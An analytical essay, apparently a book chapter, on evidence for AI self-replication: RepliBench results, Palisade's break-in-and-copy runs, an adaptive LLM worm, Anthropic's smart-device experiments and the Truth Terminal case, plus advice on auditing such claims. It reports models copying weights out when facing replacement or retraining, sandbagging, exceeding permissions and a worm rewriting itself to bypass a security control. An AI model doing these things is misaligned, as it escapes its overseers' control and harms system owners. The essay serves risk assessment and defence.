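AISI released the most thorough set of component tests, RepliBench, in April 2025. It has 20 families of tasks and 86 tasks in all, since most families come in easier and harder variants, and AISI ran it on five leading models. The families fall into four domains:

| Domain | One of the tasks | How models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Succeeded against simple security, struggled against more realistic defences |
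| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud account, including simulated email and text-message checks | Good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto computers | Copy the model and agent across a network, and see whether the copy can do the same | Could write self-spreading programs, struggled to set up a reliable agent from scratch |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling many machines to a fixed specification | Struggled to keep lasting access |

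To pass the replication task, an agent has to copy its model's weights, and the copy has to be able to make another. Fortune Cat's 371 short-lived children were copies of its harness, and they wouldn't count unless they could have repeated the whole task with their own model.

According to the AI Security Institute, the best performer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest variants of 9 families. These scores are "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so the success rate on a single attempt can be much lower.

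The clearest failure was the identity check, which no model passed. Financial companies use "know your customer" checks to verify their clients' identities. The models had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card, good enough to fool a simple version of such a check. Some drew an obviously fake card out of basic shapes. AISI expected this failure to disappear fairly quickly, because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

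An agent can start a program on a rented machine with a few commands. Lasting deployment is a different kind of problem that better image generation won't help with, because the program has to survive restarts, lost connections and people trying to remove it, with nobody around to fix mistakes.

AISI also saw models avoid tasks in subtle ways. Some skipped a step that seemed ethically dubious, and others handed in unfinished work or stopped early despite instructions. A model can therefore score low on a task it is able to do.

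### What 50% in ten attempts means

If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A pass@10 score of 50% corresponds to a single-attempt success rate of $p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10}$, or about 6.7%, so an agent can get that score while failing about 14 times out of 15.

The real rate may be higher if the family contains several tasks. The agent might always solve half of them and never solve the others, in which case its average pass@10 and its average success rate on a single attempt would both be 50%. So a pass@10 score of 50% could mean that the agent succeeds on anywhere from 6.7% to 50% of single attempts.

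To replicate, an agent must complete several steps in a row. With a 50% chance of success at each of five steps, it completes the chain about 3% of the time ($0.5^5 = 0.031$). If the 50% is a pass@10 score, the 3% figure assumes that the agent gets ten tries at every step and knows when it has succeeded. With only one try per step, its chance of success at each step is 6.7%, and it completes the chain about once in 740,000 runs.

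Real conditions are somewhere between the two. An agent that fails to install software can usually try again, but one that fails a fraud check may lose the account. An assessor should therefore ask which steps of a demonstration allowed a second try and who noticed that the first had failed, because an operator who noticed was doing part of the agent's job.

An honest video can easily mislead, because an agent that succeeds 6.7% of the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and the hobbyist needs to show only that one. But a success rate too low to support the claim "this agent replicates" may still be too high for anyone worried about escaped agents. If 100 agents each have a 3% chance of completing the chain, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

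### What a failed component test rules out

AISI says of RepliBench that, under its threat model, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It doesn't claim that a model which can perform them all can replicate.

The first half follows because a chain of steps can't succeed more often than its weakest necessary step. If every copy had to pass an identity check and no agent ever passed one, no agent would replicate, however good it was at renting servers. A developer could use such a result to argue that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing.

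But failing a step counts against a claim only if the agent needs that step. RepliBench includes taking weights from a guarded environment, which an agent with an open-weight model never needs to do. Automaton pays from a crypto wallet, which avoids some of a bank's checks. A person can also pass such checks for the agent, and AISI's paper says that human assistance might be enough to make replication possible. Hobby projects often have that assistance from the start. Failing RepliBench's identity check would therefore be strong evidence against a claim that an agent could escape without help or resources, but very weak evidence against a claim that it could copy itself with its owner's help.

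An agent that passes every component test may still fail the whole task, because the tests start from tidy conditions, while an agent working alone has to build on whatever it left behind at the previous step. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating* describes a two-stage task in which only 7 of 100 attempts got through the first stage, and all seven left poor work behind. The true success rate for the whole task was 1%, but the estimate rose to 4.3% when the testers started the second stage from a clean, human-written solution.

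Component scores can be too low if testers fail to draw out an agent's full ability or overlook another way to do the task, and too high if a tidy starting setup or an easy simulation helps the agent succeed. Testers can find out how well the skills work together only by running them together.

### The results after RepliBench

In late 2025 AISI published results covering a longer period. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These rates are averages over ten attempts at each task, not pass@10 scores. An average of 60% is a much stronger result than a pass@10 of 60%, so these rates are not directly comparable with the "15 out of 20 families" figure.

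The improvement is large, and AISI saw a similar one on software tasks that take a human expert at least an hour, where models' success rate rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. The early failures therefore do not show a permanent limit.

Still, an average can hide failures that would stop a model from completing the whole chain of steps. A model that succeeded 95% of the time on seven evaluations and never on the other four would average 60%, but it couldn't replicate if even one of those four skills were necessary. Results by domain were somewhat uneven in the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models did well at getting money and computing power but worse at installing themselves on machines and staying there.

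AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked. At the time, AISI had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. It had also searched more than 2,700 test records for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly to look less capable. It found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, but a few noticed they were being tested and behaved differently.

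AISI estimated in 2025 that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. A skill that appears in a laboratory's tests may therefore be available within a year to any hobbyist with enough hardware.

### Newer tests measure different things

AISI's figures from 2025 seem to be the latest public RepliBench results, though they are old for this field. Several newer tests use similar words for different measurements. *SOCK* (September 2025), an academic benchmark, gives models five computer tasks and combines the results into an "R-score" for self-replication. It presents its definitions and tests as the first formal ones known to its authors, although RepliBench came out five months earlier. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures what models are inclined to do. It reports finding no well-established way to divide up self-proliferation, so it uses seven capabilities borrowed from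 the behaviour of living things, ranging from self-understanding to "legacy preservation". An announcement that an agent scored 80% "on self-replication" therefore means very little unless it names the test.

The companies' own documents from 2026 also cover propensity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, attacked or used something other than its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging about GPT-6 Astra's restraint, but it doesn't mean that the model lacks the skills to replicate. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" as one of six specific ways the model might contribute to serious harm. Self-exfiltration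 means that a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control.

The best evidence on whether models can now combine the steps comes from end-to-end experiments. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, while stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process.

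## Experiments in which models copied a model from machine to machine

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided RepliBench into separate tasks, so it couldn't show whether an agent would manage them in a row. Other researchers have tested that more directly, and models have put working copies of a model on other machines. These experiments differ more than the reports can make it seem. They vary in what the model copied, who told it to, how much access the researchers gave it, what counted as success and how often it happened.

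### Copying with access supplied

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that two open-weight models could replicate themselves. The forum post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, which discusses the study, gives the success rates as 50% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 90% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Both models were weaker than the best of the time. The researchers told the models to replicate, and a trial succeeded if the model produced a running copy of itself on a separate filesystem. One computer can hold several filesystems, so a copy could count without leaving the machine. The post's answer to whether people should worry is "Yes and no", and it notes gaps in the study's statistics.

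In 2025 the Fudan group got a smaller model, Qwen2.5 32B, to copy itself in 70% of runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the group used a simple harness and gave the agent direct access to the target machine. The agent still had to move the files, install the supporting software and fix whatever went wrong. This is routine work for a system administrator, but it did copy the model's weights to another machine.

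The Fudan studies are the fairest comparison for most hobby projects, because a hobbyist's agent usually works on servers that its operator has already paid for. If someone announces in late 2026 that an agent moved an open-weight model to a rented server and started it there, the claim may well be true, but models could do much the same in 2025.

### Pressure in place of an order

Some researchers have tested whether models will copy themselves, as well as whether they can, by giving them a reason to do so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a February 2026 report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes one such test, in which the model faces a threat of termination.

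*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* summarises three earlier results:

- Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that over half of the models they tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines under software that starts and stops programs across all of them.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced.
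- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights out in 35–80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison condition.

The 0.5% figure is worth remembering when a headline says an AI tried to escape, because the model hardly ever did so until the researchers gave it a reason. The rate therefore depends on the scenario as well as the model, though the behaviour could still be harmful, since a model might meet a similar reason in ordinary use. The Kubernetes result is also limited evidence of capability. Kubernetes clusters are designed to start new instances of programs, so an agent that tries to start one there may be unable to set up a copy on a bare machine.

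### Palisade's experiment, in which the model had to break in first

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published what it believes is the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and then copying itself there. Each run in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had two simulated machines, one holding the agent and the other running a vulnerable web application. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and install a complete model on the second machine, and nobody intervened after that. A run succeeded if the new copy answered a request, whether or not it could attack anything else.

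The open-weight models copied their own weights, the software that runs them and the harness. Claude and GPT couldn't do this because they are hosted models, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, a file of about 119 gigabytes. Their results therefore measure how well a model can install another model rather than itself.

The researchers gave the agent a lot of help. They told it which machine to attack, gave that machine one fairly easy weakness and no defences, and left the machine's login details where a successful intruder would find them. They also fitted the machine with graphics processing units (GPUs), the expensive chips that run large models. The agent found the weakness and worked out how to move the weights without being told.

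| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Rate without refusals | Rate over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
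| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

Palisade's headline rates leave out refusals. For Qwen3.5-122B, the 19% rate means nine copies in the 47 runs where the model went along with the task, which is 7% of all 124 runs. Both figures are accurate, but the first measures how often the model succeeds when it tries, while the second measures how often people who gave it these instructions got a copy. Counting refusals makes the most difference for GPT-5.4, whose rate drops from level with Qwen3.6-27B's to little more than half of it.

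Refusals are poor protection against a determined operator, though. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time in this experiment, never in a follow-up with a second target, and 78% of the time with a third set of targets. Palisade found that rewording the task could get round refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can train them away. So 19% is the better figure for judging the danger from a person who wants copies, but it is based on only nine successes, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 10% to 33%.

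#### Where the runs failed

Successive Claude models improved almost entirely at the steps after the break-in. Opus 4, released in May 2025, got full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights over in only eight and produced two working copies. Opus 4.5 also got control every time and usually copied the weights, but then mostly failed to get the model to respond. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, produced 29 working copies from the 35 machines it controlled. Over those nine months, the models got much better at installing and repairing software. The targets were too easy to show whether they had also got better at breaking in.

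Qwen3.5-122B failed at a different point. It had to start a second agent to do the copying because its working text would otherwise have filled up, and it managed this in only 15 of the 30 runs in which it had control of the target. Palisade used general-purpose harnesses that it hadn't tuned to the models, so a better harness might prevent many of these failures. The paper attributes most of the later failures to overfull working text and transfers that timed out, "rather than capability limits". That seems generous, because an agent on its own would hit the same limits with nobody there to restart it.

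#### Copies of copies

A copy that answers a question may still be too badly installed to do anything more, so Palisade saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had succeeded and launched attacks on new ones from them. Excluding refusals, the copies succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target (10 of 114). Copies of those copies succeeded in 6% against the third (6 of 94). Both generations nearly always broke in, but most of their runs failed during installation, as the original's had.

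In most of these runs, Palisade's own software launched the agent at each new stage. In a stricter variant, the agent had to launch its successor itself, and Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs (6%). Palisade describes that as close to the ordinary first-stage rate of 19%, although it is only about a third as high. With so few successes, the gap could be due to chance. But only the stricter variant matches the phrase "without a human", so the evidence for that claim is two successful runs.

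Palisade also ran one complete chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine. The model broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had arranged the machines in order beforehand so that each copy could find the next target at a known address. Once the chain had started, they did not intervene until they stopped it while the last copy was still working.

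This chain is the strongest demonstration in the literature of a model spreading by itself. Because it is only one run, it shows that such a chain is possible but not how often one would succeed.

### How far a chain would get

The stage rates give a rough answer for Qwen3.5-122B. If each copy gets one try at the next machine, the chance of completing three hops is

$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.001$$

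or about one in a thousand. If each copy gets ten independent tries, the chance is

$$(1-0.81^{10})(1-0.91^{10})(1-0.94^{10}) \approx 0.88 \times 0.61 \times 0.46 \approx 0.25$$

so the same agent, with the same skills, goes from almost never finishing to finishing a quarter of the time. Counting refusals as failures lowers the two results to about one in 11,000 and 4%.

These rates are for the 122-billion-parameter model. The chain across three continents used the 27-billion-parameter model, so the rates don't show that it had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finishing. Palisade measured the smaller model's rate only at the first target, where it was 33%. If the rate were 33% at every hop and the model had one try at each, about one chain in 27 would finish.

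The second calculation depends on the attempts being independent. Ten tries help if failures come from bad luck, such as a dropped connection, but they help much less if the model lacks knowledge it needs, because it will still lack it on the tenth try. Qwen3.5-35B failed in all 25 of its attempts, and there is no reason to expect the next ten to go better. Repeated failures also give defenders more chances to notice the attempts.

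A worm also doesn't have to spread in a single chain, because each copy can attack many machines. It keeps spreading if copies are made faster than they are removed. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy. Palisade puts one replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long as successes, 17 attempts would fit into a day. The paper cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. On those figures, even the lowest of the three success rates would be high enough for the worm to keep spreading.

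But the calculation assumes a steady supply of machines as easy to break into as those in the experiment, so it is a much better guide to how a model would spread among easy targets than across the internet. A target needs two large GPUs to run Qwen3.5-122B, or one to run the smaller models. The agent must also be able to reach the target and exploit a weakness in it. Few servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. Palisade thinks finding ones that are also vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but didn't test whether an agent could do it.

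### A worm in a mock company network

Unlike the agent in the previous experiment, the one in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had to work out for itself how to spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer with no human input. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so they stop spreading once administrators have repaired the flaws those methods exploit. The worm in this experiment uses an open-weight model to devise a method for each machine it encounters.

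The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, meant to resemble a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They gave it one machine to start from, but no map of the network or list of weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, without human intervention during a run. They counted a machine as taken over once the agent had full administrative control of it, and as hosting a copy once a new agent had started there independently.

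On average, the worm correctly identified weaknesses on 31.3 machines, took over 23.1 and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. Because the agent could change its own code, Guan and colleagues didn't rely on the worm's logs for these counts and also checked each machine from outside. Few hobbyists would think to do that, though it takes little effort.

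Only 44% of individual agents' attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and two-thirds of the failures came from badly written attack code after the agent had picked the right approach. When one copy of the worm gave up on a machine, another would try later, sometimes with a password that a third had found elsewhere. This is a real example of the retries in the chain calculation, and they evidently helped a lot, at least where no defender was watching.

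The agent also adapted in some cases. Three machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and the agent took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts by reading published advisories while it worked. A few times, it rewrote its own code to get past a local security control without being told to modify itself.

#### What the worm copied

In the main runs, the worm copied its harness (the agent program) but not its model. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several networks at once, so every agent, including those on newly infected machines, sent its requests to a shared pool of model servers. Those 20.4 copies therefore don't include the weights, although the finished design is supposed to copy them too.

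Guan and colleagues tested copying the model separately, on machines with GPUs. The worm installed a working model and started a new agent in 22 of 32 attempts, about 69%. The researchers argue that the shared pool didn't inflate the worm's overall reach, because a copy that fails to set up its own model can fall back on an earlier one, but they accept that it may have made the worm look faster than it would be without the pool.

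The argument is reasonable, but it depends on at least one earlier model server staying up. The network had only five machines meant to have GPUs. If the worm took those as often as the others, and got a model running on 69% of the ones it took, it would have had about two model servers of its own. Two would probably keep it going in an undefended network, but in a defended one they would be the obvious machines to unplug. The experiment therefore supports the claim that AI worms can adapt and spread. It gives less support to the abstract's stronger claim that "self-sustaining" AI threats are no longer theoretical, because no reported run had the worm spreading across the whole network on models it had installed itself.

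The researchers also did part of the copying in advance. The model kept making errors when it wrote its own installation commands, so they built tools that packaged the program, installed what it needed and launched it. With those tools, 88% of takeovers led to a copy, though the model still had to step in when an installation went wrong. The 88% reflects the combined performance of the model and the human-written tools, so it can't be compared directly with Palisade's rates, which measure a different skill.

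Every machine in the network had at least one planted weakness, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also deliberately left out anything that would make the worm stealthier. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore concludes that the result is better evidence of adaptation than of covert operation. It adds that ordinary measures such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords and repairing known flaws would still block the worm's routes. This assessment looks right. The number of copies rose roughly in a straight line at first and then slowed, rather than doubling repeatedly as people tend to imagine, but thirty-three machines may be too few to show what would happen on a larger network.

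### Anthropic's TV boxes and emulated devices

Machines with big GPUs are scarce, so William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic asked whether a model could spread without them. Their post of 12 October 2026 concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They based this on several experiments, each of which used a different model and tested a different step. Some of the details below come from 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese press account of the post.

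| Question | Who did the work | Model installed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a small model set up another on unfamiliar hardware? | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on 8 of 9 hardware types |
| Can cheap gadgets run a useful model? | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B, split across 15 TV boxes | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |
| Can a model spread through a network? | GLM-5.2, on a separate server | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all 8 emulated devices in 4 of 5 trials |

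The hardware test is the most directly useful of these. It covered nine types of hardware, including a hobbyist circuit board, a Mac and a gaming graphics card. Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar computer can fail in many ways, and a conventional worm can't cope with a device its author didn't plan for. A nine-billion-parameter model that can get a model running on eight of the nine types could therefore remove one of the barriers to spreading.

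The TV boxes cost about $55 each and had four gigabytes of memory, far too little for the whole model, so the researchers divided it by hand and ran a small piece on each box. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 18 words a minute (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word). At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens of reasoning to break into one device and set up a copy would take about three days. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the post estimated a day or more for each copy, which is consistent with this calculation.

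Large numbers of boxes wouldn't add up to much computing power either. A real botnet (a network of hijacked machines) called Kimwolf infected over two million devices, mostly boxes of this sort. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic estimated that a network of that size would have about the power of 40 high-end GPUs. That is very little for an AI company but plenty for fraud or further break-ins, and nobody could shut down the whole network from one place.

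To test spreading, the researchers built a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, break in, transfer its files, set up a working model and continue spreading. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the process. In the fifth trial it reached seven of the eight devices, according to 华尔街见闻. Five trials aren't many, and with four successes in five, a standard 95% interval for the success rate is about 38% to 96%.

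When a copy of Qwen3.5-9B left notes for its successors about what had gone wrong, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Giving the small model Claude Opus 4.8 as an adviser didn't help, apparently because the small model failed to ask useful questions. If the notes work as well elsewhere, copies' failures would be less independent in a way that favours the worm, since each failure could improve the next attempt. The ten-tries calculation above doesn't account for this, so it may underestimate the agents' chances.

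### The objections to Anthropic's post

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, replied within a day that the experiment had been "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that Anthropic's own testing software launched the agents, the researchers explicitly told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that Kurtzer saw no self-replication, hacking or agency in the results, and that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv raised similar objections to the simplified tests.

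Zhou and Freeman had already stated most of the facts behind these objections. They described their evaluations as simplified and wrote that the open devices made the result an upper bound on success in the real world. They also wrote that the directing model ran on a separate server because the emulated devices were too small for it, and that their date for small models catching up was a rough estimate. The two sides therefore agree almost entirely about what happened in the experiment but disagree about whether it justifies the warning. Kurtzer's three complaints deserve different answers on that question.

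Kurtzer is right that this experiment didn't show self-replication. GLM-5.2 directed the worm from its own server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices. It didn't copy itself, so the experiment doesn't meet the Shanghai AI Laboratory's strict definition of self-replication. The post also doesn't report that the small model could have kept the worm spreading on its own. Unplugging the server would presumably have stopped the spread, which makes the experiment weaker support for a warning about replicators with no central off switch. Kurtzer's objection also applies to Palisade's 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, but not to Palisade's Qwen runs, in which the models did copy themselves.

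The criticism that no hacking took place is also right, since connecting to a device that has no password is hardly a break-in. This matters less than it first appears, because many cheap gadgets have terrible security, and because agents in Palisade's experiment and in the worm experiment did break into machines, though easy ones. But those agents attacked servers and computers, using models that needed a large GPU, so their success rates can't simply be applied to a nine-billion-parameter model attacking a television.

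One objection is that the agents showed no agency. The researchers did tell them to spread, so the experiment isn't evidence that a model would try to spread without being told to. But the post is mostly about capability, and a criminal who released such a worm would give it the same order. The objection would be a good reply to a claim that models are trying to escape, which isn't what Zhou and Freeman concluded.

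The "engineered to succeed" criticism is fair in that the researchers removed obstacles. But the test still separated stronger models from weaker ones, because one model passed four times out of five while the smaller open-weight models couldn't finish under the same conditions. It seems to measure whether a model can stay on track through a long task, which the smaller models couldn't do.

#### Which conclusions survive

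An open-weight model can install a working copy of itself on another machine if the machine has suitable hardware and someone has supplied access. The Fudan studies and Palisade's runs support this, and it no longer seems worth disputing. Open-weight models can also, less reliably, break into easy, undefended targets and copy themselves onto them. Palisade's chain shows that the copies can sometimes do the same.

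The warning about smart ovens is still only a forecast. Gemma 4, a fairly capable model, ran slowly on cheap boxes after people set it up. GLM-5.2 spread through weakly protected devices while running on a proper server. No experiment has had a model small enough to run on the boxes spread itself across them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That is a reasonable expectation, given how quickly Claude went from 6% to 81% on Palisade's test. But GLM-5.2 was tested on weakly protected devices and had a separate server to run on. A small model on real gadgets would also have to get past whatever security they have, while generating text at only 18 words a minute.

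Defenders would also have some advantages. A model that spreads has to send gigabytes of data between devices that don't normally communicate, and Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect these transfers and isolate the affected customers. Palisade is less hopeful about detection in data centres, where people move large models and start new model servers every day, and where its agents used several transfer methods. Television boxes may be easier to infect than servers, but the infections may also be easier to detect.

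None of the experiments had the agent pay for its own machines, as a self-funding hobby agent would need to, or tested whether a copy could last for months while people tried to remove it.

| Experiment | What it showed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of runs | Breaking in; any need to reach a different computer |
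| Fudan University, 2025 | Qwen2.5 32B copied itself in 70% of runs, with direct access to the target | Breaking in; copies that make further copies |
| Tests under pressure, 2024–2026, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory's | Some models try to copy themselves when a scenario gives them a reason | Breaking in; whether a copy could survive outside the test |
| Palisade, May 2026: open-weight models | Models broke in and copied themselves in 0–33% of runs without refusals; one chain made three hops | Finding targets; defences; a success rate for the full chain |
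| Palisade, May 2026: Claude and GPT | The newest versions broke in and installed Qwen's weights in 81% and 33% of runs without refusals | Copying their own weights; finding targets; defences |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | A worm spread its harness to 62% of a network; in a separate test, it installed a model in 69% of attempts | Spreading on models it had installed itself; defences; secure machines |
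| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026: hardware and TV boxes | A 9B model set up another on 8 of 9 hardware types; 15 cheap boxes ran a 26B model | Spreading; a model that divides itself among the boxes |
| Zhou and Freeman, October 2026: emulated devices | GLM-5.2 spread another model to all 8 devices in 4 of 5 trials | Logins; copying its own weights; running without a separate server |

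## Finding out what the agent did and what people did for it

The researchers who ran those experiments mostly wrote down what they had done for the agents, which is why critics such as Gregory Kurtzer could be so specific. Hobbyists' announcements rarely include such an account. An assessor has to ask for one and check it against other records, since the person who writes it is usually the person making the claim.

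### What to ask for

| Ask for | What it may reveal | Check it against |
|---|---|---|
| The complete log of the run, with times | Restarts, gaps, steps that a person took | Bills from the model company and the server host |
| Everything the agent read as instructions | A plan or a piece of text that a person supplied | Dated versions of the project's files |
| A list of human interventions | Repairs, approvals, choices between drafts | Login records for the server and accounts |
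| The name of each account holder | Who can stop the agent or spend its money | The companies' account records |
| Every other run, including the failures | A lucky run presented as a typical one | Total spending on models over the period |
| The code, model version and settings | Whether anyone else can get the same result | A rerun by someone outside the project |

Even honest operators forget things, and someone who restarts a frozen program at two in the morning may not think of it as helping.

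The last column matters because an operator can edit a log. Bills are especially useful. If the published run used $40 of model calls and the month's bill came to $2,000, the operator still has to explain $1,960, enough for about 49 more runs. For a future run, the operator can also publish a daily hash of the log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the log still matches its hash, nobody has edited it since the hash was published, though it may have been incomplete to begin with.

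The assessor should check separately who holds the agent's accounts, because a wallet can make an agent look more independent than it is. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, treats a wallet as a form of automation because the agent can pay without waiting for approval, but its operator can still shut down the machines it runs on. The assessor should find out who else has the wallet's key, who can log in to the server, and who would get the money if the project ended.

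For each human step, it helps to record who had the idea, who made the decision and who carried it out. An operator might open an account with a particular company because the agent asked for it, or might pick the company and have the agent fill in the form. A count of interventions would treat these cases as equal, even though the agent chose the company only in the first.

The final check is to run the published code again on new accounts, with the same model and starting money and nobody from the project involved. The number of runs needed depends on the claimed success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time would fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time, so five failures are strong evidence against that claim. An agent that succeeds once in 15 attempts would fail five times in a row about 71% of the time, so it would take about 50 straight failures to provide equally strong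 evidence. Cost needn't be an obstacle for cheap agents, since five runs like the 14-day automaton's would cost under $200 in model calls.

A rerun can fail even if the original claim was true. The supplier may have retired the model, or a way of making money may have stopped working once other people copied it. The assessor should then try to repeat the parts that don't depend on the market, such as starting a copy of the agent.

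### Truth Terminal, the "AI millionaire"

Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher in New Zealand, created Truth Terminal in 2024. He trained Meta's open-weight Llama model further on his own conversations with Claude Opus and gave it an account on X, where it posted obscene jokes and musings about a meme religion. That October, its cryptocurrency holdings passed a million dollars. The Donut's *How a bot created a new “meme religion” – and became the first AI millionaire* called it the "first known autonomous AI millionaire in history". *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) also presented it as an autonomous chatbot that produced its posts independently. Marc Andreessen had an interest in the story because he had given the bot $50,000.

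The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey decided which ones appeared. *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker's BBC feature from October 2025, reports that the bot can't post without Ayrey's input. The model reads its feed and drafts several responses, and he tries to pick the one that best represents what it means. If a draft looks dangerous, he asks for more. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) adds that Ayrey filtered out racism and chose which posts to answer. Ayrey described his part in much the same way in CIP's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, where he said "I select branches" and wondered where the agent was in all this.

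The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes Ayrey as saying the bot writes all of its own tweets and that he doesn't inject messages into its prompts. This is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because someone who writes none of the words can still greatly influence what an account is like by choosing among drafts dozens of times a day.

The bot got rich from a coin it didn't create. On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of its posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new joke currency based on the meme religion. According to Lazar, nobody knew who had made it, though Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something similar. Ayrey says neither he nor the bot made it. An assessor would want to know who did, because a coin launched by a stranger is better evidence of the bot's influence than one launched by a friend of the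 project.

Before the bot endorsed GOAT, Ayrey asked it several times whether it approved of the coin and looked through its possible answers. He told Walker that the bot approved in basically all of them, so he allowed the tweet. Those repeated answers are much better evidence of the model's tendencies than a single answer would be. But Ayrey raised the question, and the model was quite likely to approve of a coin based on a joke it often made.

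The money came from Andreessen's Bitcoin and from traders who sent the bot coins. Traders often send joke coins to well-known accounts in the hope that an endorsement will raise the price. In *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*, Ettinger quotes a sceptic who pointed out that the balance didn't come from trading profits. The Donut reports that the bot bought $20,000 of GOAT, but if so, somebody made the purchase from a wallet that Ayrey said he controlled. He planned to connect the bot to the wallet so that it could see the balance, which suggests that at the time it couldn't. In 2025 he set up the Truth Collective to own the wallets until the law lets an AI own property.

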